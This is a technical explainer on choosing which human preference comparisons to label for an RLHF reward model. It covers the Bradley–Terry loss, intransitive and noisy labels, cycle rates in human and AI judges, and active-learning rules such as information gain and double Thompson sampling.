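# Choosing which human comparisons to collect for a reward model when the budget is fixed and the labels are inconsistent

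## How human comparisons train a reward model

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a candidate output and returns a single number, called a score or reward. Developers train it on human judgements so that outputs people would prefer get higher scores, then use the scores to improve another system, usually a language model. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it played a large part in turning text predictors into assistants such as OpenAI's InstructGPT. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), describes the common way to build a reward model, which is to replace the last layer of a pretrained language model with a small component that outputs one number.

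Most of the judgements are comparisons, in which a person sees two outputs for the same prompt and says which is better. Each answer is a label, and one comparison can receive several labels, from one person or many. In *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture from his course on RLHF, Lambert puts a typical contract with a data vendor at about $500,000, and much of the first batches is wasted while the goals and method are being settled. Because labels are expensive, someone has to choose which pairs people will compare, knowing that the answers will sometimes contradict each other.

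### Why people compare outputs instead of scoring them

Annotators struggle to apply a 1-to-5 rating scale consistently, although a rating seems to carry more information than a choice between two outputs. One annotator's 4 may be another's 3, and the same annotator may grow stricter over an afternoon. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that a person judging a single item has no reference point and must keep their own standard consistent, whereas in a comparison each item is the reference point for the other. Asking people to write the ideal output also avoids scales, but it is slow and expensive, and people can often tell which of two answers is better even when they could not have written either.

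A comparison yields at most one bit of information and doesn't record how much better the winner was. Some datasets recover part of this missing information with graded answers. For example, annotators for early versions of Anthropic's Claude used an eight-point scale running from one output to the other. But according to Lambert, almost everyone reduces the grades to a winner and a loser before training.

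### The Bradley–Terry model and its loss

Something has to turn wins and losses into scores. The standard choice is a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two outputs, their difference is the reward gap, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Training looks for the scores that make the collected labels most probable. In practice this means minimising the negative log-likelihood, which for one label is

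loss = −ln σ(r(winner) − r(loser))

If the reward model scores A one point above B, the predicted chance that a person picks A is σ(1) = 0.731. The loss is −ln 0.731 = 0.313 if the person picks A and −ln 0.269 = 1.313 if the person picks B.

| Reward gap | Chance that the higher-scored output wins | Loss if it wins | Loss if it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.313 | 1.313 |
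| 2 | 0.881 | 0.127 | 2.127 |
| 3 | 0.953 | 0.049 | 3.049 |

A label changes the scores more when the model considered it less likely. The size of the loss's slope with respect to the gap between the scores is one minus the probability the model gave that label. At a gap of 1, the slope is 0.731 for the unexpected label and 0.269 for the expected one. At a gap of 3, the ratio is about twenty to one. An accidental click therefore does more damage on an easy comparison than on a hard one.

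Even perfect scores leave some loss. If A really is one point better, people will still choose B 27% of the time, and the average loss cannot fall below 0.582. This remaining loss is label noise. It is greatest in a near-tie, a comparison where the score gap is close to zero and the label is close to a coin flip.

The formula contains only differences, so adding ten points to every score changes nothing, and a score of 3.2 means nothing by itself.

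Bradley–Terry has long been used to rank sports teams, but reward modelling is a more unusual application. *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025) contrasts it with a public chatbot leaderboard that compared 130 models more than 1.7 million times, with each model appearing in over 26,000 comparisons on average. In a reward-modelling dataset, an output typically appears in only one comparison. Ten thousand outputs then come with 5,000 comparisons, but estimating a separate score for each of N outputs would take on the order of N log N comparisons, or roughly 92,000 here before any constant factor. A reward model can work with fewer only because it generalises. It computes scores from features of the text, so a label on one pair shifts the scores of every output with similar features. This is also why the choice of comparisons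 matters, since some labels inform the scores of many of the outputs the model will have to score, while others inform very few.

### The selection problem

Suppose a developer has 10,000 prompts and samples four outputs for each. Every prompt gives six pairs, so there are 60,000 possible comparisons. These form the pool. The budget is 5,000 labels, enough to cover one comparison in twelve if none gets a second label. Kaufmann and colleagues set this up as a problem of active learning, the branch of machine learning in which the learner picks its own training examples. A collection of this kind usually runs as a loop:

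1. Annotators label a first batch, often a random one, and the developer fits a reward model to it.
2. A selection rule, which the literature calls an acquisition function, gives every comparison left in the pool a number.
3. The comparisons with the highest numbers, say 500 of them, go to the annotators.
4. The developer adds the new labels to the old ones and refits the reward model.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the budget runs out, here after ten batches in all.

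Drawing comparisons at random is the baseline that every other selection rule has to beat. More sophisticated rules aim to select comparisons whose labels will reduce model uncertainty, which is the uncertainty about the reward function that further labels would remove. This is difficult because a predicted probability of 50% that one output is preferred can mean either that the model was trained on nothing like these two outputs, or that it was trained on many similar ones and the two are equally good.

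Which comparisons are worth collecting depends on how the reward model's scores will be used. One goal is to predict which output people will choose in a comparison the model has never seen. Developers measure this as accuracy on held-out labels, and it is the easiest goal to check.

A second goal is best-of-N selection, in which the language model writes N outputs and the user gets the one the reward model scores highest. Only the top-ranked output matters here, so accuracy, the share of pairs ordered correctly, can be a poor measure of how well a reward model selects. Eight outputs, for example, form 28 pairs. A reward model that ranks the worst output first but orders the other seven perfectly gets 21 pairs right (75%), yet the user gets the worst output. A reward model that ranks the best output first but reverses the other seven gets only 7 pairs right (25%), yet the user gets the best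 output.

The third goal is a better policy. The policy is the language model, viewed as something that chooses outputs. Training raises the probability of high-scoring outputs and penalises moving away from the original model. Liu and colleagues give a closed form for the ideal trained policy, which multiplies the original probability of each output by exp(r/τ), up to a normalising constant, where r is the output's reward and τ sets the strength of the penalty. With τ at 0.5, a reward gap of 1 between two outputs multiplies the odds of the higher-reward output over the other by about 7.4. If the reward model overstates that gap as 2, the factor is about 55.

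So the sizes of the gaps matter for training but not for best-of-N. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only needs to get the order right, since any increasing transformation of the true reward has the same optimum. That is correct for best-of-N. But the closed form shows that when training with a penalty, such a transformation changes the optimum unless it only shifts or rescales the scores, which adjusting τ can undo.

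Training also shifts the policy towards outputs that the reward model scores highly, including some that it scores highly by mistake, and a pool drawn from the original model may contain few of those. Lambert therefore treats accuracy on held-out comparisons as an unreliable stand-in for policy quality. Direct preference optimisation, a popular method that trains the policy on the labels without a separate reward model, has the same selection problem because its loss is the Bradley–Terry loss with the policy's own log-probabilities in place of the scores.

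### What one score per output assumes

A developer who gives each output a single number assumes that people's preferences can be ranked in a consistent order. In *Intransitivity of Preferences*, Tversky (1969) defines preference by frequency, because people who face the same choice twice do not always answer alike. A person prefers A to B if they choose A more than half the time. This definition leads to two versions of transitivity, both of which apply when a person chooses A over B at least half the time and B over C at least half the time.

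- Weak stochastic transitivity: A then beats C at least half the time.
- Strong stochastic transitivity: A then beats C at least as often as the larger of the other two rates.

Bradley–Terry implies both because gaps add up. The gap between A and C is the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C. If neither of these is negative, their sum is at least as large as either one. Since σ rises with the gap, the chance that A beats C is then at least as large as both the chance that A beats B and the chance that B beats C.

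The model requires more than strong transitivity. If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, the odds are 1.5 and 2.33, their product is 3.5, and A has to beat C 77.8% of the time. Some departures from this prediction are much more serious than others. If A instead beats C 90% of the time, both weak and strong transitivity hold and only the logistic curve is wrong. At 65%, strong transitivity fails, which rules out every model that computes the probability as an increasing function of a score gap, although a majority of comparisons still favors A over B, B over C and A over C. At 45%, weak transitivity fails too, because C now beats A more often than not, and no assignment of scores can put A above B, B above C and C above A.

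### Where inconsistent labels come from

Labels are inconsistent when no single ranking can satisfy them all. Three quite different things produce this, and money cures only one of them.

Random error is the mildest kind of inconsistency. If one person's true scores for A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0, and the Bradley–Terry formula generates one label for each of the three pairs, the labels will form a circle about one time in eight, even though the person's preferences are not circular. Collecting more labels on the same pairs averages out these errors. Some statistical models account for carelessness by multiplying the reward gap by a reliability factor, which is small for people who often make mistakes. As long as the factor is positive, it moves a probability towards or away from one half without changing which output the person favours.

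Disagreement between people is another matter, and here everyone may be perfectly consistent. Take three annotators who never make a mistake:

| Annotator | Ranking | A or B? | B or C? | A or C? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C | A | B | A |
| 2 | B, C, A | B | B | C |
| 3 | C, A, B | A | C | C |
| Majority | none | A, 2 to 1 | B, 2 to 1 | C, 2 to 1 |

The majority prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, which voting theorists call Condorcet's paradox. Ellenberg (2014), in *How Not to Be Wrong*, points out that majority rule works best with two options and begins to contradict itself with more. Hiring three hundred more annotators with the same mix of views would only establish the two-to-one margins more precisely. A reward model trained on the pooled labels must still give each output one score, and those scores won't match any of the three people's preferences.

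The remaining source is a stable circular preference within one person. *REBEL* (Gao, Chang and colleagues, 2024), which presents a method for training policies, reports that intransitive preferences are frequently seen in practice. But a circle in pooled labels could come from any of the three sources, so evidence for this one has to come from experiments that question the same person many times.

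May (1954), in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, used observed circles to argue that utility theory cannot describe many real preferences even approximately, and proposed a framework that predicts circles when a choice depends on many criteria. The table above shows how this can happen if the three annotators are replaced with three criteria, such as accuracy, clarity and tone, and one person chooses whichever output wins on two of the three.

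Tversky described a different mechanism, in which people attend to different attributes in different pairs. Suppose an employer cares most about intelligence but knows that the test scores are imprecise, so he ignores small differences and decides those cases on experience. Applicants x, y and z score 2, 3 and 4 on intelligence and 6, 4 and 2 on experience, and a difference in intelligence counts only if it exceeds 1. Then x beats y and y beats z on experience, but z beats x on intelligence. An annotator who puts accuracy first, but lets style decide when two answers are about equally accurate, follows the same rule.

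To see whether anyone chooses this way, Tversky built five gambles, *a* to *e*, in which the prize fell from $5.00 to $4.00 in small steps while the chance of winning rose from 7/24 to 11/24. Participants saw the chances only as sectors of a disc, so the chances of neighbouring gambles were hard to tell apart. He selected eight participants who seemed prone to circular preferences in a preliminary session with 18 Harvard undergraduates. Each of the eight then faced every pair twenty times over five weeks. Six of them violated weak stochastic transitivity, five at the 5% significance level. The first participant chose the bigger prize in 75% to 85% of the choices between neighbours, yet chose *e* over *a* 85% of the time. When Tversky explained transitivity to the participants afterwards, they were almost certain that their choices had obeyed it.

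This is evidence that such circles can occur under conditions designed to produce them. Tversky acknowledged this and listed several earlier experiments, including May's, that had found no significant violation. The circles also depended on how far apart the options were. Among 36 other students, 13 showed the pattern with the original gambles, but only 6 did when he widened the steps in probability.

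Researchers still dispute whether even his eight participants had circular preferences. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober reconsidered his data in *Transitivity of Preferences* and argue that unambiguous evidence is lacking. Someone whose ranking changes from week to week could be transitive at every moment but circular on average, as the three annotators are. If shifting rankings are the cause, the five choice rates in a circle of five gambles cannot add up to more than 4, because any one ranking agrees with at most four of the five links. The first participant's rates add up to 4.10. With twenty choices per pair, treated as independent, the excess is about half a standard error, so shifting rankings could still explain even this striking case. Under either explanation, a reward model that gives each gamble one fixed score cannot reproduce those choice rates.

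## Measuring how inconsistent the labels are before spending the budget

Labels can form a cycle, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A, because an annotator made a slip, because annotators disagree or because an annotator's preferences are circular. The cycle looks the same in each case, but extra labels only help with slips. A developer can find out which cause is most common by spending a small part of the budget on labeling some comparisons more than once.

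### A pilot with three parts

With 5,000 labels to spend, a workable pilot takes 40 random prompts from the pool and three outputs for each. Every prompt gives three pairs, so there are 120 comparisons. Three annotators each label all 120, and a week later each of them relabels 15 complete triples. That takes 360 + 135 = 495 labels, about a tenth of the budget, and the same labels serve all three parts of the pilot:

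- The same person labels the same pair twice. A reversal cannot come from disagreement between people, so it reflects label noise, plus any change of mind during the week.
- Several people label the same pair. If they disagree with each other more often than they reverse themselves, the excess comes from real differences between them.
- One person compares three outputs in all three ways. Pooling different people's rankings cannot cause a circle here, so it must come from noise or from that person's own preferences.

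You can estimate an error rate from how often people reverse their answers when asked the same question twice. *Testing transitivity in choice under risk* (Birnbaum and Schmidt, 2009) does this for choices between gambles, using a model in which each choice has its own error rate and each person has their own pattern of preferences, transitive or not. If each of a person's two answers is independently wrong with probability e, the answers differ with probability 2e(1 − e). A reversal rate of 20% then means an error rate of about 11%.

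An annotator's two answers to the same comparison may not be independent, because an annotator who remembers the first answer may repeat it, which makes the labels look less noisy than they are. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober recommend separating all the comparisons of interest with decoys, which are unrelated comparisons that make earlier answers harder to remember (*Testing transitivity of preferences on two-alternative forced choice data*, 2010). Swapping the left and right outputs the second time also keeps a habit of clicking on one side from looking like consistency.

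Annotators also have to judge the three pairs of a triple separately, because pairs derived from a single ranking of the three outputs can never form a circle.

A pilot of this size can detect only large effects. With 135 repeated pairs, a reversal rate of 20% has a margin of error of about plus or minus seven percentage points, and more if the three annotators differ a lot in how careful they are.

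### Counting circular triads

Three outputs whose labels run in a circle are called a circular triad. When one person has compared every pair in a larger set, the statistician Maurice Kendall's formula gives the number of circular triads from the win counts alone:

circular triads = C(n, 3) − the sum over outputs of C(wins, 2)

Here n is the number of outputs, C(n, 3) is the number of triples they form, and C(wins, 2) is the number of pairs among the outputs a given output beat. The formula works because exactly one output beats the other two in any triple without a circle. An output with three wins does this in three triples, one for each pair of outputs it beat. Adding up C(wins, 2) over all outputs therefore counts every triple without a circle once, and the remaining triples are circular.

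| Output | Wins | Triples in which it beats both others |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3 |
| B | 3 | 3 |
| C | 2 | 1 |
| D | 1 | 0 |
| E | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 10 | 7 |

Five outputs form ten triples, and three of them are circular. That is slightly worse than guessing, since flipping a coin for every pair would produce 2.5 circular triples on average. Each triple has eight possible outcomes, two of which are circular.

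One set of five is still weak evidence about an annotator. An annotator who picks at random produces three or more circular triads 53% of the time and none 12% of the time, so having none doesn't prove that someone was paying attention. The count becomes useful when it covers many sets. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012), a statistical review, describes a study that used transitivity to check the reliability of wiring experts, who judged which of two situations in an aircraft was riskier. This kind of reliability doesn't guarantee accuracy, because an annotator who always picks the longer answer will never produce a circular triad.

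### How many circles noise produces by itself

If A, B and C have true scores of 2, 1 and 0, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that A beats B 73% of the time, B beats C 73% of the time and A beats C 88% of the time. The three results form a circle if A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, or if all three are reversed.

0.73 × 0.73 × 0.12 + 0.27 × 0.27 × 0.88 = 0.128

So 12.8% of such triples come out circular with one label per pair. The rate depends on how close the outputs are:

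| Neighbouring pairs decided | Top against bottom decided | Triples that come out circular |
|---|---|---|
| 50 to 50 | 50 to 50 | 25% |
| 60 to 40 | 69 to 31 | 22.2% |
| 73 to 27 | 88 to 12 | 12.8% |
| 88 to 12 | 98 to 2 | 2.8% |
| 95 to 5 | 99.7 to 0.3 | 0.5% |

An observed cycle rate of 15% could therefore simply reflect many near-ties in the pool. The rating scale also affects the cycle rate. Lambert contrasts a five-point scale that lets annotators rate two outputs as about equal with Claude's eight-point scale, which had no neutral answer. Without one, annotators have to decide near-ties almost at random, and these choices are the largest source of accidental cycles.

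The developer can use the reversal rate to estimate how many circular triples to expect from noise. Under Bradley–Terry, the expected share of circular triples is never more than half the average reversal rate of their pairs. The two are equal for exact ties, where people reverse themselves half the time and a quarter of triples are circular. In the 73-to-27 example, half the average reversal rate is 16.7%, and the expected share of circular triples is 12.8%. If the pilot's annotators reverse themselves on 20% of pairs, noise should make at most about 12 of their 120 triples circular on average. A count of 15 could easily be chance, but 30 would need an explanation other than noise.

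### Telling true circles from noise

Labeling each pair several times and taking the majority removes some accidental circles, but not all. The last row of this table shows a true circle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two to one.

| Underlying preferences | Circular with one label per pair | Circular by majority of five labels |
|---|---|---|
| Three exact ties | 25% | 25% |
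| A ranking, neighbours decided 73 to 27 | 12.8% | 2.7% |
| A circle, every link decided 2 to 1 | 33% | 50% |

With one label per pair, the true circle is hard to tell from three ties. Five labels per pair separate the true circle from the clear ranking, but three ties still produce a circle a quarter of the time, as they would with any odd number of labels. The developer therefore also needs to know how large each majority is.

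Even when one person prefers A to B, B to C and C to A by clear majorities over repeated comparisons, each choice may follow a consistent ranking that shifts from day to day. If shifting rankings explain all the choices, the rates for A over B, B over C and C over A cannot add up to more than 2, a limit called the triangle inequality.

Regenwetter and colleagues illustrate the limit with two advisors who choose between meeting places on campus. One always picks the place nearest to the classroom where she has just taught. She chooses A over B, B over C and C over A two thirds of the time each, so her rates add up to exactly the limit of 2. The other picks A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time and A over C 70% of the time, which means he picks C over A 30% of the time. His majority choices form a consistent ranking, but his rates add up to 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.3 = 2.1, so no mixture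 of rankings could produce them.

Testing the limit takes many repeats. With twenty independent labels on each pair, the sum has to reach about 2.3, or about 77% on every link, before chance becomes an implausible explanation. That requires 60 labels from one person for a single triple. *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences*, a study of decision making after brain injury, collected fifteen choices on each of the ten possible pairs of five items. As its title indicates, choices can be erratic without being circular. Because the test needs so many labels, a developer can run it on only a handful of suspicious triples, not on a whole collection.

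When Regenwetter and colleagues applied the limits to Tversky's eight participants, six had choice rates outside them, but only one violation was statistically significant. They then repeated the experiment with 18 students not screened for circular choices. Each student compared every pair of gambles twenty times in each of three sets of five. Two sets offered cash prizes, and the third offered prizes such as coffees and film rentals. Only two of the 54 data sets violated the limits significantly, both from the same student, while a 5% false-positive rate would produce two or three.

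The same experiment shows that a count of circular triples can mislead. Each data set contained twenty rounds of ten triples, 200 in total. The two data sets that significantly violated the limits had 29 and 46 circular triples. Twelve others had more than 29, and six of those fitted the mixture of rankings perfectly. The highest count was 55, close to the 50 expected from coin flips, and that student did not significantly violate the limits. *Advancing preference testing in humans and animals* proposes reporting an "intransitivity ratio" as one measure of a ranking's quality. A high ratio is a reasonable warning of noisy labels but poor evidence of circular preferences.

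These results may not settle the matter. The test correctly rejected the mixture of rankings in 76.6% of simulated data sets whose true rates lay at random points outside the limits, but it would miss mild violations more often. It would also miss someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A half the time and the reverse the other half, because that person chooses each output in a pair 50% of the time. Regenwetter and colleagues concede that a mixture of intransitive preferences might also fit their data. Ranyard and Taylor read the evidence differently in *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, which reviews six replications of Tversky's task and reports that many individual data sets violate weak stochastic transitivity in the way their model predicts. Shifting rankings can also produce such violations, so their finding doesn't rule out that explanation.

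Relabelling complete triples in the pilot partly covers the blind spot, because it shows whether a person repeats the same circle. Noise alone would repeat a circle in the same direction in 0.8% of triples under the 73-to-27 ranking, and in 3.1% for exact ties. Even if all 45 relabelled triples were exact ties, only one or two should repeat. If eight did, a developer would have good reason to collect 60 labels on each of a few of them. If circles still appear in those labels, statisticians can split the table of preferences into a part that scores explain and a cyclic part, as in *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (2024).

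### How often annotators agree

Agreement between annotators is the figure RLHF projects most often publish. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained InstructGPT on rankings of outputs. The figure usually quoted for agreement among its labellers is about 73%.

The rate at which two people agree is lower than the chance that one person's label favours the better output. If two people share the same scores and each independently has a 73% chance of picking the better output in a pair, they agree only 0.73² + 0.27² = 61% of the time. To agree 73% of the time, each would need about an 84% chance of picking the better output.

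The figure also doesn't separate noise from differences in taste. If the same people would reverse themselves on 27% of pairs, noise alone would produce 73% agreement. If they would reverse themselves on only 10%, two people would disagree on 10% of the pairs where their real preferences match and on 90% of the pairs where their preferences differ. An overall disagreement rate of 27% would then mean that their preferences differ on about 21% of pairs.

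Among newer datasets, *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports agreement of 81% on objective tasks and 76% on subjective ones for labels from people alone. Labels from language models alone reached 75% and 63%, and a procedure that combined people, language models and retrieval reached 93% and 84%. These figures compare ways of producing labels, so they don't show that ordinary annotators agree more than they did in 2022. The lower agreement on subjective tasks is consistent with differences in taste, but those tasks may also contain more near-ties.

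### Cycle rates in human labels

Published cycle rates for human comparisons of language-model outputs are hard to find. *Skywork-Reward-V2* asserts that human preferences are often intransitive and that cycles arise among inconsistent labels on similar prompts and responses, but it supports its procedure with agreement rates, not a count of cycles in human labels. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) looks for intransitivity in two public preference datasets, but it breaks down the results by model, not by annotator.

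The usual ways of collecting labels help explain the gap. Most outputs appear in only one comparison, so there are no triples to check, and InstructGPT's rankings could not contain a circle within one labeller's answers. Even a large dataset may not help. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) presents 1.3 million human preferences between long answers to questions. All but about 50,000 come from votes on Reddit and Stack Exchange, where a comment counts as preferred if it was posted later than another and still has a higher score. Because these preferences follow numerical scores, they cannot run in a circle.

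The closest substitute is the gamble experiment, in which the students chose one pair at a time. The counts Regenwetter and colleagues published work out to circular triple rates of 10.9% and 11.5% for the two sets of cash gambles and 2.7% for the gambles with other prizes. The same 18 people produced all three rates, so the rate depends heavily on what people are comparing, and we can't assume any of the three holds for essays or code.

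### Cycle rates in AI judges

Language models that act as judges are much easier to test than people, because a researcher can ask them to compare every pair of outputs. *Taming the Judge* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured how often judges' choices conflict on RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models, excluding ties. Averaged across judges, 4.9% of prompts had at least one circle (A beats B, B beats C and C beats A) among their outputs, and the highest rate for any judge was 6.7%. These rates count prompts, not triples, so they depend on the number of outputs per prompt. A judge that flipped coins would have a rate of 25% with three outputs, 62.5% with four and 88% with five. A low conflict rate also doesn't guarantee accuracy, since DeepSeek-V3.1 had the lowest rate but was often wrong.

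*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) counted circles among triples on AlpacaEval, a set of varied instructions. For each instruction, a judge compared the answers of three models. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, 4.0% of triples were non-transitive when the models differed clearly in quality and 8.5% when they were similar, the pattern near-ties produce. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, the rate was between 21% and 23% however similar the models were, not far from what coin flips would produce. Averaging GPT-4-Turbo's preferences over all instructions left no circles among the 20 models compared.

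Jahan and colleagues found rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5 on long answers. These judges are now old, and their rates vary too much for any one to be typical.

There are better reasons not to use such figures as estimates for people. Xu and colleagues traced part of the problem to position bias, a tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. They showed the model judge each pair twice in each order, averaged the results, and set the model to vary its answers as little as possible. A human annotator usually sees a pair once, in one order, and may be tired. The benchmark figure also excludes ties, while a pool of outputs sampled from one language model may contain many near-ties.

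Pooling different rankings can create cycles, in which A is preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) argues that this can happen even within one model, if its answers reflect several competing sets of preferences. Human datasets usually pool single labels from many people with different tastes, and the cycle rate of one AI judge doesn't measure the disagreements between those people.

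## Choosing comparisons by the model's uncertainty

A pilot shows how noisy the labels are, but the developer still has to decide which of the 60,000 comparisons in the pool to buy. A common approach is to buy the ones where the reward model is most uncertain. Measures of this uncertainty can rank the same pool very differently, because only some of them include label noise.

Most of these rules need several reward models instead of one. An ensemble is a set of reward models trained on the same labels from different random starting points. Its members make similar predictions where the labels determine the scores. Elsewhere, their predictions vary with the starting point, so the spread of the predictions is an estimate of model uncertainty.

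### Predictive entropy

The simplest rule works with a single reward model. Entropy measures, in bits, how unpredictable a label is. If p is the predicted chance that A beats B, then

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

One rule is to collect the comparisons whose predicted labels have the highest entropy. If p is the reward model's predicted probability that the labeler prefers the first response, the entropy is 1 bit at p = 0.5, 0.47 bits at p = 0.9 and 0.08 bits at p = 0.99. With an ensemble, p is the average of the members' predictions.

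Predictive entropy takes little compute. The model scores the four outputs for each of the 10,000 prompts once, and each comparison then takes one subtraction and one formula. But under the Bradley–Terry model, the entropy of a single model's prediction depends only on the size of the predicted reward gap, so a rule that picks the highest-entropy comparisons picks those with the smallest predicted gaps. Early on, many gaps are small because the model has learned very little. As it improves, more of the small predicted gaps are true near-ties, and the rule still picks them.

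### Ensemble disagreement

Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, describe a rule that Christiano and colleagues used in 2017. Each ensemble member votes for the output it scores higher. If a fraction f of the members vote for A, then

disagreement = f(1 − f)

The variance of the ensemble members' votes is zero when they are unanimous and 0.25 when they are evenly split. With n members, this takes n times as much compute as predictive entropy, because every member has to score every output.

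Votes are a coarse measure because, with five members, the formula can only give 0, 0.16 or 0.24, so thousands of comparisons in a large pool may tie for the highest score. Votes also don't reflect how confident each member is. Members that predict 0.51 and 0.49 split the vote in the same way as members that predict 0.99 and 0.01, even though the first group agrees that the comparison is a near-tie. Using the variance of the predicted probabilities instead of the votes distinguishes these two cases.

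### Information gain

Information gain is the expected reduction in model uncertainty from one label. Houlsby and colleagues showed in 2011 that it can be calculated from the members' predictions:

information gain = H(average prediction) − average of H(each member's prediction)

The first term is the total unpredictability of the label. The second is label noise, the unpredictability that would remain if we knew which member was right. Subtracting the second from the first leaves the part due to model uncertainty.

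Suppose an ensemble has four members, and all four predict a 0.5 chance that A beats B. The average prediction is 0.5, which has an entropy of 1 bit. Each member's prediction also has an entropy of 1 bit, so the information gain is zero. For another comparison, the four members predict 0.1, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.9. The average is again 0.5, with an entropy of 1 bit, but each member's prediction has an entropy of about 0.47 bits, so the information gain is about 0.53 bits.

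Suppose the annotator picks A both times. In the second comparison, the members that predicted 0.9 gave this label nine times the probability that the members that predicted 0.1 did. If we thought each group had a 50% chance of being right beforehand, the group that predicted 0.9 now has a 90% chance. In the comparison where every member predicted 0.5, the label doesn't help us tell which member is right, because they all gave it the same probability. Predictive entropy is at its maximum of 1 bit for both comparisons because it depends only on the average prediction, which is 0.5 in each.

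| Members' predictions | Predictive entropy | Vote disagreement | Variance of predictions | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1.00 | tied votes | 0 | 0 |
| 0.51, 0.49, 0.51, 0.49 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.0001 | 0.0003 |
| 0.1, 0.9, 0.1, 0.9 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.53 |
| 0.6, 0.9, 0.6, 0.9 | 0.81 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.09 |

In the last row, all four members score A higher but disagree about the reward gap, which is 0.4 for two of them and 2.2 for the other two. Vote disagreement is zero, so a rule based on it would never select this comparison. Information gain is small but positive, which matters if the scores will be used to train a policy.

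Choosing comparisons by information gain avoids only the near-ties that the ensemble members agree are near-ties. If two members put the reward gap at −0.5 and 0.5, a label provides an expected 0.044 bits of information. If they put it at 2.5 and 3.5, they still differ by one point, but a label provides only 0.008 bits, because a one-point difference changes the predicted probability most when the gap is near zero.

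The rule needs the same scores as ensemble disagreement and only a little more arithmetic. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan et al., 2019) applied it to robots that learn a person's preferences from comparisons, choosing one comparison at a time and updating the model after each answer. This approach is greedy, meaning it ignores how one question affects the value of later ones. Even so, the paper proves that with a finite pool of comparisons and no sampling error, it collects at least 63% of the information in the best possible sequence of the same length. With about three times as many labels, it collects at least 95% of that amount. The guarantee doesn't cover buying the 500 highest-ranked comparisons at once, since many of them may be nearly identical.

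### Double Thompson sampling

Information gain values all model uncertainty equally, even when it concerns outputs that no user will ever see. Suppose four ensemble members give these scores to four outputs for the same prompt:

| Member | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 0 | −2 |
| 4 | 2 | 3 | −2 | 0 |

The members agree that A and B are much better than C and D. They disagree by one point over A and B and by two points over C and D. A label on C against D has an information gain of 0.47 bits, compared with 0.16 for a label on A against B. Choosing by information gain would therefore select the comparison between the two bad outputs. That label wouldn't help the developer choose between A and B, because members 1 and 3 agree about C and D but disagree about A and B.

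Double Thompson sampling compares outputs that each have some chance of being the best. Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, used it as follows:

1. The language model writes 100 candidate outputs for a prompt.
2. The program draws one ensemble member at random and takes the candidate that this member scores highest.
3. It draws a member again and takes that member's highest-scored candidate.
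4. If both draws give the same candidate, it repeats the third step up to 30 times, and then falls back on a random second candidate.

If z and z′ are the two members drawn, the formula is just

first output = argmax r_z(output), second output = argmax r_z′(output)

where argmax means the candidate with the highest score. In the table above, this always compares A with B.

Dwaracherla and colleagues tested the rule with an ensemble of ten small networks on top of Gemini Nano, a small language model from Google. A reward model built on the larger Gemini Pro simulated the annotators, and its labels followed the Bradley–Terry formula. They then had each trained reward model pick the best of 100 outputs for each of 2,048 new prompts, and measured how often the simulated annotators preferred its choice to an ordinary Gemini Nano output.

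Dwaracherla and colleagues also tested a second ensemble rule, infomax, which selects the comparison with the highest variance in predicted probability. It did very well in the early batches but later fell far behind double Thompson sampling, which had the highest final win rate of the four methods they compared, including random pairs. They suggest that infomax kept collecting information about outputs that were already clearly poor. A rule that favoured high-scoring outputs but used only one reward model also did worse than double Thompson sampling, so the uncertainty estimate seems to have mattered.

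This test suits double Thompson sampling because the reward model only had to identify the best output. A developer who wants to predict people's choices between arbitrary outputs also needs to know about C and D. The simulated annotators had no circular preferences, which can lead to poor choices under all of these rules.

Generating the candidates takes the most compute. With one comparison per prompt and 100 candidates for each prompt, 5,000 labels require 500,000 outputs, compared with 40,000 for the whole pool in the running example. Infomax uses the same number of candidates and also has to check all 4,950 pairs for each prompt.

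### Where the uncertainty estimate comes from

Every rule here except predictive entropy needs a set of plausible reward models. In principle, these come from the posterior, the probability distribution over the model's weights given the labels. But even a simple bell-curve approximation of the posterior needs a covariance matrix, which records how uncertain each weight is and how the errors in different weights are related. For a model with 7 billion weights, this matrix has about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, so developers use rougher approximations.

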